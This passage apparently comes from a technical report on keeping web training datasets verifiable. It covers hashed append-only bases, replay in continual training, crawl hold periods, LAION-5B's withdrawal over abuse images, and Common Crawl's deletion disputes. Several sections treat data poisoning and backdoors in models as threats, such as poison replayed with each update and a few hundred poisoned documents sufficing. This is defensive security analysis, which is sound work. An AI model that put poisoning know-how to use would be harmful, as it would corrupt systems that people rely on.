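An append-only base keeps the earlier data and its hashes unchanged, and each update adds a separately hashed batch. The provider then has to check only the additions. A transparency log makes it possible to confirm that the base has not changed.

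Keeping the base also helps with training. Continuing to train an existing model on new data takes less computation than starting again, but the model tends to forget older material. Li and colleagues reduced this forgetting by mixing old data into each update, a method called *replay*. With half old and half new data, and a gradually falling learning rate, their updated model predicted web text about as well as a series of models retrained from scratch roughly every two years, while using 62% less computation.

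*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports an experiment in which the benefit of thirteen successive updates depended heavily on replay. Without replay, the updates improved the score by only 2.5 points over never updating, which could easily have been chance. With half replay, they improved it by 16.8 points, and each update cost about half as much as retraining.

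In *TiC-LM*, replaying old data helped with mathematics and NumPy but hurt performance on Stack Overflow and PyTorch, where old answers conflict with current ones. Replay may also carry a security risk that neither experiment measured, because if the base contains undiscovered poison, a client who replays it trains on the poison again with every update.

With continuous crawling, new pages pass through automatic filters and join the dataset within hours or days instead of waiting for the next release. An attacker therefore doesn't need to predict a capture date, and moderators have little time to repair a bad edit before the crawler copies it.

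Garg and colleagues found preliminary evidence that filtering picture datasets with existing CLIP models biases the selection towards older pictures. A provider that crawls continuously but never updates its filter might therefore lose some of the benefit of collecting newer pictures.

Continuous crawling is worthwhile only if developers also train often. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), major updates to a model's base are rare, and a page added to a dataset today may wait months for the next one. If developers do train continuously and in date order, they train on the newest and least reviewed pages last. Fabre and colleagues found that a model trained this way is most accurate on recent facts, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakens a backdoor. These results suggest that poison in the newest data could have more influence than the same poison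 in older data, though neither team tested this.

Live retrieval leaves the training data alone and fetches pages when a user asks a question, so the system can use news from the same hour. It also brings back the main weakness of link lists, because whoever controls a page when it is fetched decides what the system reads. A published hash does not help, since the purpose is to get content that may have changed.

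Damage from a bad retrieved page is easier to reverse than damage from bad training data. The page affects only the answers that use it, and once someone corrects or blocks it, new answers no longer depend on it. A developer who finds the same false claim in training data may have to retrain the model.

Retrieval doesn't fully solve the problem of old knowledge. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) tested several ways of adapting models to real events from 2024 and 2025 and found that existing approaches had trouble keeping a model's knowledge coherent as the facts changed. A model can retrieve a current page and still combine it badly with what it learned earlier.

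### A hold of one day or thirty

Suppose a provider releases a snapshot every 30 days. Its crawler works at a steady pace for 14 days, as long as Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl took. The provider then holds the snapshot for *h* days. The crawler can start on the next snapshot during the hold, so a longer hold does not make releases less frequent.

On release day, the last page fetched is *h* days old, the first is *h* + 14 days old, and the average age is *h* + 7 days. Just before the next release, each page is 30 days older.

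| Time since capture | Hold of 1 day | Hold of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average at release | 8 days | 37 days |
| Greatest at release | 15 days | 44 days |
| Average just before the next release | 38 days | 67 days |
| Greatest just before the next release | 45 days | 74 days |

A client who downloads at a random time gets pages that are 23 days old on average with the short hold and 52 days old with the long one. These ages count from capture, so the text itself may be much older.

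The extra 29 days are a much smaller share of the average page's age by the end of a model's use than at release. Suppose a developer downloads the snapshot on release day, takes six months to train and test a model, and offers it to the public for a year. By the end of that year, the average page is about 556 days old with the short hold and 585 with the long one, a difference of 5%.

At the average rates Longpre and colleagues measured, 29 days would mean a loss of about 0.03 points for pretraining data and about 0.2 points for fine-tuning data. These conversions are rough, since they measured whole years and the loss may not build up evenly. A model meant to discuss last week's news would lose much more, but it would need live retrieval with either hold.

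A short hold therefore does almost no harm to the model. Common Crawl released its August crawl about four days after the crawler finished, so a one-day review could fit into the existing schedule. A thirty-day hold is also acceptable for most models, but it is harder to justify because one day would be enough to catch most of the bad edits that Wikipedia's volunteers reverse, and waiting longer does little on websites without moderators. The longer hold makes sense only if the provider uses the time to inspect the data.

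### When to freeze and when to renew

Freezing a dataset makes the most sense for models that need general language skills and stable knowledge. It also gives researchers years to examine the data, and each item they clear remains cleared, whereas a constantly renewed dataset always has new items to inspect.

The web may also be getting worse as a source. In the two collections that continue past 2022, Thomas and colleagues found that the estimated share of AI-generated text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November of that year and then rose sharply. They used an automatic detector, which makes mistakes, but the frequency of four phrases typical of AI-generated text followed the same pattern. A snapshot from before 2022 contains mostly human writing that no later crawl can replace. This is a good reason to keep old snapshots, but not a reason to train only on them.

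The case for renewing training data is strongest where an outdated answer can do harm, as in law and medicine. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on questions about legislation, describes earlier tests of eight large models on medical questions. The models did much worse when newer evidence had changed the accepted answer, and often gave the old one. A developer of a medical system who refused all new data for fear of poisoning would be accepting this known problem to avoid a possible one, since nobody has yet confirmed a split-view attack on a real training set.

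Most developers would probably do best with a large hashed base and small, frequent additions from the fields that change fastest. This fits Thomas and colleagues' recommendation to use old data less often instead of discarding it. A small batch of new documentation or medical guidelines is also far easier to check than another two billion web pages. But even small additions need strict checks, since a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough for some attacks.

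The experiments on old data included no deliberate poisoning, and the poisoning experiments did not test whether models knew recent facts. To measure security and freshness together, researchers could plant the same short-lived bad edits in a series of snapshots, train models with different holding periods and amounts of replay, and test each model for the planted behaviour and its knowledge of the past year.

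## Cases in which frozen data had to be changed or withdrawn

A provider that wants to keep a dataset exactly as it was captured may still have to remove illegal images, private photographs of children, or articles that publishers never agreed to share. LAION and Common Crawl have both faced such problems and handled them differently. The public learned of these cases because a researcher investigated or a publisher complained, so they can't be used to estimate how often keeping data unchanged conflicts with a provider's other duties.

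### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION tried to filter out child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before it published LAION-5B in 2022. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some had got through. Thiel used cryptographic hashes, automatic classifiers, searches for pictures similar to ones already found, and PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash that Microsoft developed. Outside parties then verified new candidates. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the study covered more than 32 million entries and confirmed 1,008 images, which the researchers thought was probably "a significant undercount". The confirmed images amount to about one in 5.8 million of LAION-5B's links.

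On 19 December, LAION took down the dataset and every derivative it knew of, and urged anyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It told Fortune (2023) that it was acting out of caution and would republish the datasets once they were safe. LAION had learned of the study from Bloomberg a day before Stanford released it. It later complained that Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months and should have warned it first.

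The withdrawal lasted more than eight months. On 30 August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B after removing 2,236 suspect links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had identified.

### A second use for the hashes

LAION could not safely search for the illegal images by opening its links, because downloading them could itself have been a crime. Instead, it could compare the image hashes it had computed in early 2023, as a defence against poisoning, with the hashes that child-protection organisations keep of known abuse images. Any matches would identify known images without anyone having to open them.

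| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total that LAION reports | – | 2,236 |

The three counts add up to 2,861, presumably because some links matched more than one list. If so, at most 1,147 of the links matched the two charities' lists, and nearly half of the total matched only Thiel's much shorter list.

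One likely reason is that resizing a known abuse image creates a file with a new cryptographic hash, which may not be on the charities' lists. Thiel had used PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash that can recognise such copies, and could then give LAION the cryptographic hashes of the files it found. Perceptual hashes are valuable for this kind of search, although they are a poor defence against a skilled poisoner.

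The charities supplied MD5 hashes, so a provider that had kept only SHA-256 hashes could not have compared them. A provider that computes both while it still has the files can use SHA-256 to guard against tampering and MD5 to search lists like the charities'.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to material that its partners knew about in July 2024. It argues that more than half of the links were probably dead, since Stanford had confirmed only 1,008 as live. The figure is less certain than that description suggests, because it leaves out altered copies that nobody had hashed and any picture that LAION failed to download in 2023 and so never hashed. It also can't include abuse images that nobody has identified.

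To reduce the risk from unknown images, LAION removed about 65 million more links that both an automatic score and a keyword search had flagged. A stricter version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 176 million links. These filters may catch images that aren't on any list, but they inevitably discard many legal pictures.

### Cleaning copies that people already have

LAION also suggested a way to clean older copies. A university that has the original list and the pictures it downloaded, for example, can compare its list with Re-LAION-5B and delete the rows missing from the new version, along with their pictures. It doesn't have to download the whole collection again or find out which pictures were illegal.

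LAION could not publish the 2,236 links on their own, because the list would have been a directory of abuse images. Someone who compares the old and new versions of the dataset finds them mixed in with tens of millions of other deleted links. A provider could remove poisoned images the same way, and would usually have less reason to hide which ones they were.

The method works only if the people who hold copies use it. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would "absolutely have CSAM" unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. LAION has no complete record of who downloaded it. It now asks users for their affiliation before they can download Re-LAION-5B, which should make it easier to contact them if it has to withdraw data again.

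Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Developers had used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, for example. Thiel's recommendations therefore cover existing models as well as datasets.

### Private photographs and copyrighted text

Re-LAION-5B also leaves out some pictures that were legal but private. In May 2024 Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them, but removed every link in its dataset that matched the list.

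Hash lists are little help in finding photographs that families would rather keep private, because no organisation keeps a database of them all. Somebody has to notice each picture and report it. Deleting the link from the dataset leaves the photograph online, where another crawler can find it.

In copyright disputes, providers have sometimes withdrawn a whole dataset. Sterling (2024), in *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset*, reports that a person offering a Dutch training dataset took it offline after agreeing to a cease-and-desist order from BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy group. The year before, a Danish group had forced the removal of Books3, another large dataset. Withdrawing a whole dataset is simple, but it also removes data that nobody objected to, and it doesn't remove existing copies.

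### Whether Common Crawl can delete a page

Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so it can't tell publishers that it only provides links. Tobitt (2026) writes in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Common Crawl had agreed to remove articles from *The New York Times* and had confirmed a similar request from the Danish Rights Alliance. *The Atlantic* found that material from both was still available, and on 4 November 2025 it accused Common Crawl of apparently lying to publishers about what it was doing.

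Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). Skrenta denied lying to anyone and wrote that the archive's WARC files are in an "immutable format" and that Common Crawl cannot edit them after publication without breaking their integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools and indexes. Skrenta added that nobody at the foundation had ever claimed removal was instant or complete.

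The reply rejects the accusation of dishonesty but supports the main factual point, that the pages can remain in the published files. A publisher that searches the index and gets "no captures" might reasonably conclude that its articles are gone. Skrenta says this result reflects how Common Crawl generates its indexes and does not show what it has stored.

Calling the WARC format "immutable" is also misleading, because anyone who controls the storage can write a new file that leaves out a record. The good reasons to avoid this are that it would change the file's hash and might shift the position of every later record, which would make the index wrong.

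Removing a publisher's articles could take considerable work. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 100,000 WARC files for that month, which works out at about 22,000 pages per file. If a publisher had 10,000 pages in the crawl, each could at worst be in a different file. Common Crawl would then have to rewrite a tenth of the archive, or nearly 9 tebibytes, and do similar work for every earlier crawl that contained the publisher's articles.

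Cost seems to be the real obstacle. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, which represents large US publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. It alleged that the foundation had sometimes confirmed it was complying with a request, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems prevented it. This is one side's account in a legal dispute, and Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. But an organisation would have no reason to discuss the cost of complying if it considered compliance impossible.

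BREIN's account also seems to conflict with Skrenta's. On the day that Skrenta wrote that the files could not be edited, BREIN announced that Common Crawl was removing more than 2 million Dutch news articles from its database, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. BREIN may have meant that Common Crawl would hide the articles in its index, or Common Crawl may have been willing to rewrite some files after all. Searching the index could not settle this, so someone would have to check whether the articles were still in the archive files.

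Hiding a page in the index mainly affects people who look up single pages. A developer who downloads whole archive files to train a model doesn't need the index and will still receive the page. If someone found a poisoned page in the August 2026 archive, hiding it in the index wouldn't stop developers from downloading it with the August files, and leaving its address out of later crawls would protect only future snapshots.

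Skrenta argues for keeping the archive whole because the public should have a shared historical record of the web. Researchers also need stable data to repeat one another's experiments. Publishers reply that they never agreed to be part of the record, and that AI companies use it to build products that compete with them. Hashes can make deletions less harmful, but they can't resolve this dispute.

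### Opting out of Common Crawl

Website owners can block Common Crawl's crawler by naming it in their robots.txt file, as Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. This affects future crawls and leaves earlier captures in place. Publishers can also send a legal request.

Until late 2025, users of Common Crawl's data could not easily tell which publishers had sent it a legal request. In the mailing-list discussion *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl* (2025), Common Crawl's Greg Lindahl told a user that such publishers were not directly visible in the data. That September, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing an "Opt-Out Registry" of every legal request it had received, so that users would know about them. The announcement contains no promise to delete earlier captures.

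In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of its members. Its *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026) says that some of them had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier without success. The letter quotes Common Crawl's own terms of use, which reserve the right to remove any content at any time and for any reason. The Alliance also objects that the registry is hard to find on the website and contains no instruction to clients to avoid the listed publishers' content. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers opted out, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. By June, the Alliance's entry in the registry covered more than 900 news websites.

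In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) wrote that Common Crawl was still refining the registry and helping to develop a technical standard that website owners could use to state how others may use their content. In late November 2026, Common Crawl's website still linked to the registry, under the new name "Opt-Out Ledger".

A client can use the registry to delete listed websites from archives it has already downloaded, without waiting for Common Crawl to change the files. The method is crude because it removes every page on a listed website and misses copies of its articles elsewhere. Like hash checks, it works only if clients choose to use it.

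### Deleting data while keeping the rest verifiable

A provider can delete an item and still let clients check everything else. In the small Merkle tree from the section on hash checks, the four rows have the hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the provider deletes the third row but keeps *c*, the root does not change. A client can still verify the fourth row, because the proof consists only of *c* and the joint hash of *a* and *b*. If the deleted row held a news article, the remaining hash contains none of its text.

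Some hashes could still reveal what the provider deleted. If a row consisted of a person's name and web address, someone could hash likely combinations until one matched. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to each row before hashing it, and deleting the number with the row. The provider has to build this into the design from the start, and it can't protect information in copies that other people already have.

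The provider would then release a new version with a signed list of changes. The list would give the roots of both versions and, for each deleted row, its identifier, the date of deletion, and a general reason. A client with the old version can delete the same rows, build a new tree from what is left, and compare its root with the published one. If the roots match, the provider made no other changes. Without this check, an intruder could use a revision to slip in new rows. The list would also help people notice if someone had used false complaints to get good data deleted.

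LAION's revision shows why such a list would help. The original dataset had about 5.85 billion rows and Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion, more than 320 million fewer. LAION reports removing 65 million or 176 million, depending on the version, and does not explain the rest. The explanation may be harmless, such as a different way of counting, but a client cannot easily find out.

LAION also states that every row in the new version comes from the old one, so no unchecked links could have been added during the revision. A client needs the original list to confirm this, but LAION had urged people to delete or clean it. If LAION had published a Merkle root in 2022, it could now supply a short proof for each remaining row, and clients could check the claim without keeping any of the deleted links.

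An exact list of deletions is suitable for poisoned data or copyrighted articles but not for abuse images, because anyone with an old copy of the dataset could use the list to find the images. The provider should instead mix the illegal rows with many other deletions, as LAION did, without giving a separate reason for each row. Clients can still confirm that nothing else changed, but they can't tell whether each deletion was justified.

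Common Crawl could apply the same idea to its archive by replacing a deleted page with filler of the same length and leaving the page's hash in the index. The other records would then stay in their places. Whole-file hashes would change, so Common Crawl would need to publish new ones, but clients could still check every other page individually.

Deleting a page's content but leaving its index entry alone might preserve more evidence than hiding the page. Project Timestamper's timestamps cover whole blocks of Common Crawl's index. If Common Crawl rewrote a block to hide one page, the block would no longer match its timestamp, and clients could not use it to check the other pages unless somebody had kept the original. Deleting only the content would avoid this problem, as long as the page's address was harmless to publish.

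Clients also need to learn that an old version has been withdrawn, especially those who always request one exact version, since they would never receive the cleaned one automatically. The provider can't add a notice to the frozen files without changing their hashes, so it would have to publish a separate signed status file for software to check before each download or training run. An attacker could try to keep a bad version in use by sending clients a status file from before the withdrawal. Each status file should therefore have an expiry date, after which the software stops until it receives a newer one.
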